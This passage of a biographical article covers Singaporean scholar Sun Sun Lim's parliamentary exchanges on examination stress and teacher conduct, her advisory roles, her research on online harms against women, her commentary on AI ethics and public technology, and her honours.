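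The ministry also defended having students collect their national examination results at school. It said that friends, teachers and counsellors were there to support them, and that many students wanted immediate advice about where to study next. It had already stopped announcing the top scorer in the examination at the end of primary school, and some schools gave out results in classrooms rather than in the hall. The ministry promised to keep reviewing how schools release results, but announced no change.

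Much of the rest of the reply described reforms already under way. Schools had begun a pilot in which students take each subject at the level that suits them, instead of being sorted into streams. More secondary schools and colleges were admitting students for strengths other than examination marks, and adults could return to study later. These routes make a bad result less damaging, which addresses one cause of the fear. The ministry also asked parents to praise effort as well as results, much as Lim had in her own articles.

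It said that teachers were trained to treat failures as setbacks from which students can learn. It conceded that "there may be instances where this can be done better" and noted Lim's feedback.

She returned to the subject in the budget debate a month later, speaking about building positive learning environments. Indranee Rajah, the second minister for education, replied that teachers sometimes have to be strict, but that schools would step in over unprofessional conduct such as "deliberate attacks on students' self-esteem". In *MOE FY2020 Committee of Supply Debate Response*, Rajah (2020) also said Lim had acknowledged that the vast majority of teachers behave professionally and with care. Rajah's answer was firmer than the one in February because it named behaviour that schools would not accept, although she did not say how a student could report it.

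Rajah also said that the ministry would give teachers more training in building good relationships with students. Every school would have a peer support system by 2022, and secondary schools would teach students about mental health. She was answering several members, two of whom had specifically asked for more mental health education, so Lim was not the only member behind these measures.

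## Advisory roles, public writing and honours

Lim had been advising government committees for thirteen years when she entered Parliament. She dates her first appointment, to the National Internet Advisory Committee, to 2005. She then joined committees on media policy and on the social effects of new media, and sat on the National Youth Council from 2009 to 2011. From 2006 to 2012 she served on the national committee on youth guidance and rehabilitation, which deals with young offenders and teenagers at risk of offending.

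### Councils and panels

In 2025 SMU listed Lim as a member of the Media Literacy Council, the Singapore Environment Council and the SkillsFuture Research Advisory Panel. The government set up the Media Literacy Council in 2012 to teach the public to use the internet safely and critically. The Singapore Environment Council, where Lim became a director in 2019, is a charity that certifies greener products and runs environmental programmes for schools and companies. The SkillsFuture panel advises on research connected with the national adult training scheme. Lim probably joined it after December 2022, because it is not on her curriculum vitae from that month.

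Her dates on the Media Literacy Council are uncertain. Her curriculum vitae lists her as a member from 2014 to 2016, but the biography at the front describes her as a current member, as did SMU in November 2022. She may have served a second term, or the line in her biography may be out of date.

Lim joined the Social Science Research Council in 2020, four years after the education ministry founded it to direct and fund research on Singapore's society. The council was already funding her study of digital disruption at work and an S$8.5 million project on human development on which she was a co-investigator. SMU no longer listed her membership in 2025, so her term had probably ended.

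She also has advisory roles abroad. Since 2015 she has advised Global Kids Online, a research network on children's internet use that involves the LSE and UNICEF. The International Panel on the Information Environment, whose scientists assess evidence on problems such as disinformation, lists her as a member on its page *Prof. Sun Sun Lim*.

### Online harms against women and girls

Lim's work on online harms is better documented than her advice to these bodies. In July 2021 the communications ministry launched the Sunlight Alliance for Action to tackle online harassment, grooming and the publication of private images without consent. A senior minister of state and a senior parliamentary secretary chaired it. Its 48 members included researchers, lawyers, social workers, students, and staff from Google, Meta and TikTok, and they split into five working groups. Lim calls herself the coordinator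 of the research group, while SMU says she co-led it.

In an interview about the alliance, Lim said she wanted to give other researchers in Singapore useful guides and to influence public policy. Her group began with an online poll in January 2022. It drew 1,049 responses, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022).

Lim spoke on the panel at a webinar for young people where Sunlight AfA released findings from a poll on online harms. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Sunlight AfA Releases Topline Findings from Poll on Online Harms at Webinar* (2022) reports that 47 per cent of respondents had personally experienced at least one type of online harm, and 31 per cent had experienced or witnessed harm directed at someone because of their gender. It also reports that 57 per cent knew little or nothing about where to get help. Asked how best to reduce gender-based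 harm, 43 per cent chose stricter enforcement of the law. Respondents thought technology companies had the most room for improvement, and that a system for reporting complaints would do most to encourage victims to act.

The alliance compared women with men in its final report, *Tackling online harms, especially those targeted at women and girls*, in July 2022. Female respondents were less likely than males to feel safe from online harms (60.9 per cent compared with 72.1 per cent) and less likely to know where to find help. Women aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to experience gender-based harm. About 43 per cent of all respondents either thought that seeking help would make no difference or did not know what to do.

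The 47 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the poll counted minor and serious harms alike. It defined online harm as any use of the internet that causes harm or suffering, and the common types ranged from friend requests under fake identities to cyberstalking. The answers about seeking help are more useful because a government can act on them by publicising helplines and requiring platforms to handle complaints properly.

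Lim's group also drew up a research roadmap. It called for:

- agreed definitions of the different harms
- studies of victims, bystanders and people who take part in abuse
- research on why some people cope better than others, including the influence of family and class
- reviews of how apps are designed and how they handle reports
- regular checks on whether laws, public education and company measures work.

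The last of these was badly needed. The alliance's own evidence of results included a workshop for about 30 students, after which the share who knew about platforms' safety features rose from 68 to 100 per cent. That is a good result for one session, but it does not show that the students were safer online.

#### What followed

Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher who worked on the poll, wrote that speakers in Parliament cited it during proceedings on the government's White Paper on women's development. Several alliance members founded a charity, SG Her Empowerment, to support victims. The Law Society's pro bono service committed about 100 volunteer lawyers to free legal clinics.

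The alliance's two chairs also presented the ministry's proposed codes of practice for online safety as an example of the alliance's influence. Parliament gave the regulator powers over social media services later that year. The poll provided figures in support of such measures, but the ministry had consulted more than 300 people in the months before the alliance began, and many had already asked for legal protection and better support for victims.

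The ministry later funded a broader study by Chew, Soon and Kaur (2025), *Online Harms in Singapore*. They thank Lim and two other research collaborators for reviewing the work. The researchers compared laws with platforms' rules, held focus groups with 79 people and then ran a survey. Respondents most consistently rated sexual content shared without consent, the promotion of dangerous behaviour and targeted harassment as severe. They thought the most useful remedies were holding perpetrators legally accountable and getting platforms to remove harmful content faster, much as respondents had in 2022.

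Chew and colleagues recommended making deepfake pornography an explicit crime, without requiring prosecutors to prove intent. They wanted platforms to publish their response times and meet minimum standards set by the authorities. They also asked the government's planned Online Safety Commission to explain clearly how victims can complain and how long a case should take. These proposals are much more specific than the 2022 roadmap, and a later researcher could check whether the government carried them out.

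### Singapore Computer Society

Lim's longest commitment in the Singapore Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, has been to its Women in Technology chapter, which offers women in the industry mentoring and peer support. She advised the chapter's founding committee from 2018 to 2020 and became its vice president in 2021. She also spoke about women in the technology sector during the 2019 budget debate and wrote "Women in Tech: What Must Change and Why" for the society's magazine in 2020.

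In 2023 the society and the Singapore Institute of Directors launched a programme to prepare women in technology for company boards, according to ASEANTechSec (2024). The programme fits the chapter's aims, but it is unclear how much Lim contributed.

She also sits on the executive committee of the society's AI ethics and governance group. The society's main publication in this field is the *AI Ethics and Governance Body of Knowledge*, a reference for people who design training courses. When the communications minister launched it in October 2020, he said businesses needed experts to advise them on using AI responsibly, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The publication partly addressed the problem Lim had raised in Parliament the year before, because a company will struggle to adopt voluntary guidance if nobody on its staff knows how to apply it.

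The Singapore Computer Society's *AI Ethics & Governance Steering Committee* lists the members of the original committee that oversaw the document, and Lim is not among them. Privacy World's *Singapore Strengthens Her Commitment to Responsible AI* (2024) reported that the society released a second edition in August 2024, after rapid advances in AI. There is no sign that Lim wrote any part of either edition.

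### Newspaper column and views on AI

Lim lists 77 newspaper and magazine commentaries published from 2007 to the end of 2022. She wrote many of them with Bouffanais, her engineering colleague at SUTD. In April 2022 The Straits Times launched her column, TechTalk, with a piece on the design of the government's digital shopping vouchers for households. Her other subjects that year included the constant pressure to upgrade devices and "shadow banning", in which a platform quietly makes a user's posts harder to find.

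She was writing about AI and data before she entered Parliament. In January 2019 she and Bouffanais called in the French newspaper *La Tribune* for national councils on digital ethics. In December 2020 she co-wrote a Straits Times article headed "Moving AI ethics beyond guidelines". The headline suggests some impatience with the voluntary approach she had asked the minister about in 2019.

Lim collected 50 of her commentaries in *Humanising Technology* (2025). She dates the book to 2026, but the catalogue entry gives 2025 and she launched it in Copenhagen in November 2025. The chapter on AI ethics, "Ethical AI: Beyond Proclamations and Platitudes", takes up about a fifth of the book. The other chapters cover design and data, families, skills, and making technology work for everyone.

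#### Knowing when not to use AI

In August 2025 Lim responded to the prime minister's National Day Rally speech with *How Not To Use AI Is A Skill Singapore Must Master* (2025). She argued that knowing when not to use AI is as vital as knowing how to use it. Since AI is here to stay, she wanted education to change at every stage of life, starting with pre-school, so that existing divides do not widen. Her research with the sociologist Jean Yeung had found that young children from lower-income families were more likely to spend long periods on digital devices unsupervised, which put them at greater risk of excessive use and unsuitable content.

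That research is a good reason to worry about unequal supervision at home, but it covers devices in general and cannot show which uses of AI harm learning. A stronger objection is that people learn a tool's limits by working with it. In a commentary listed on The Business Times' *Leslie Teo* page, Leslie Teo, a senior director at the national programme AI Singapore, argues that knowing how to use AI is no longer enough and that people develop capability by building with it.

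Teo was not replying to Lim, and their positions are compatible, because a student who builds software with AI still has to decide which parts to work out alone. But Lim's advice will last only if it is based on what a person needs to practise, since advice based on what AI does badly dates quickly. For example, her column "What AI still can't do" appeared in September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT came out.

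#### Trust in public technology

The opening essay of *Humanising Technology* is about bus and train fares. Singapore's transport authority had tried to replace the EZ-Link stored-value card with SimplyGo, which keeps the money in an online account. Commuters complained that they could no longer see their fare and balance at the gate, and the government kept the old cards in use. Lim told Roy Choudhury that the new system had failed to convince people that the payment had gone through, the fare was right and their money was safe.

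Engineers could build something from each of her three examples, such as a clear confirmation, an itemised fare or a visible balance. The examples therefore largely answer two possible objections, that commuters mainly wanted information and that "trust" is too vague a goal for an engineer. The essay is more useful as advice on design than as a general theory of why people accept new technology.

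Lim applies the same idea to AI in government. She told Roy Choudhury that chatbots could guide residents through housing, education and subsidy applications at any hour and in several languages, and that data systems could find people who need help but have not asked for it. She wanted such systems to be fair, accountable and explainable, with "robust oversight by humans in the loop". These conditions closely resemble the principles of the government's 2019 framework, so they do not take the debate far beyond guidelines.

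Her proposals also face two practical difficulties. Agencies have to combine personal records to find vulnerable people, which may make those people trust the government less. And officials who check hundreds of automated recommendations a day may simply approve them. Their oversight has little effect unless they have the time, information and authority to disagree.

Chatbots may also be least helpful to residents who struggle with any digital service. Lim has studied older people's use of technology since at least 2003, and in a May 2025 commentary she asked designers to consider their needs and called for more support for people who help ageing parents online, according to Singapore Management University (2025). Helping caregivers is sensible, but it does little for older people who have nobody to ask and may still need in-person service at a counter.

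When Roy Choudhury asked about the coming year, Lim said she was studying AI governance frameworks more closely and was most excited about AI that supports human judgement in public service. Her concerns about AI mostly involve fairness, skills, children and public trust. She does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

### Honours

The University of Copenhagen awarded Lim an honorary doctorate on 14 November 2025. She was the first Singaporean to receive one, according to Singapore Management University (2025). The degree is the highest academic honour the university gives to people who have not defended a doctoral thesis in Denmark (University of Copenhagen, *Honorary doctorates*). Most recipients are foreign scholars who have contributed to research at Copenhagen. Lim has advised two research projects there, one since 2015 and the other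 since 2021.

Two Copenhagen professors, Stine Lomborg and Klaus Bruhn Jensen, nominated her. In the University of Copenhagen's *HUM's new honorary doctors study how we navigate complex cultural landscapes* (2025), Lomborg praised Lim's studies of how young offenders use media. Lim had used the Asian concept of "face", a person's standing in the eyes of others, to explain why these teenagers are especially vulnerable to gang pressure. Lomborg said the research had helped social workers prepare young people for such pressure. Nominators write to persuade, so this claim would be stronger if it came from social workers. Lomborg also noted that the idea of transcendent parenting now extends to adults who care for elderly parents.

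The International Communication Association, the main international body for communication scholars, made Lim a Fellow in 2022 in recognition of distinguished scholarship. In her curriculum vitae she describes the title as an honour for the top 1 per cent of communication scholars worldwide. The association elects Fellows from nominations rather than ranking scholars, so the figure mainly reflects how few Fellows there are.

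Lim is a fellow of the Singapore Computer Society. The society gives fellowships to people in senior technology posts with an established reputation in the field, according to the National University of Singapore's *Ms Tan Shui-Min conferred the Singapore Computer Society Fellowship* (2022). Lim probably received hers between 2023 and early 2025, since she did not list it in December 2022.

Lim was named on the Singapore 100 Women in Tech list for 2020, according to IMDA's *Full name list of the SG100WIT List*. She and SMU say the honour was for her pioneering research on technology and society, but IMDA's entry for her mentions only her professorship, her time in Parliament and her part in founding the Computer Society's women's group. SMU also lists her among the Top 50 Asia Women Tech Leaders for 2024, the award's first year.

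Before the 2015 prize for her flipped classes, Lim had won her faculty's teaching award at NUS every year from 2005 to 2009 and the university-wide teaching award in 2006 and 2008.
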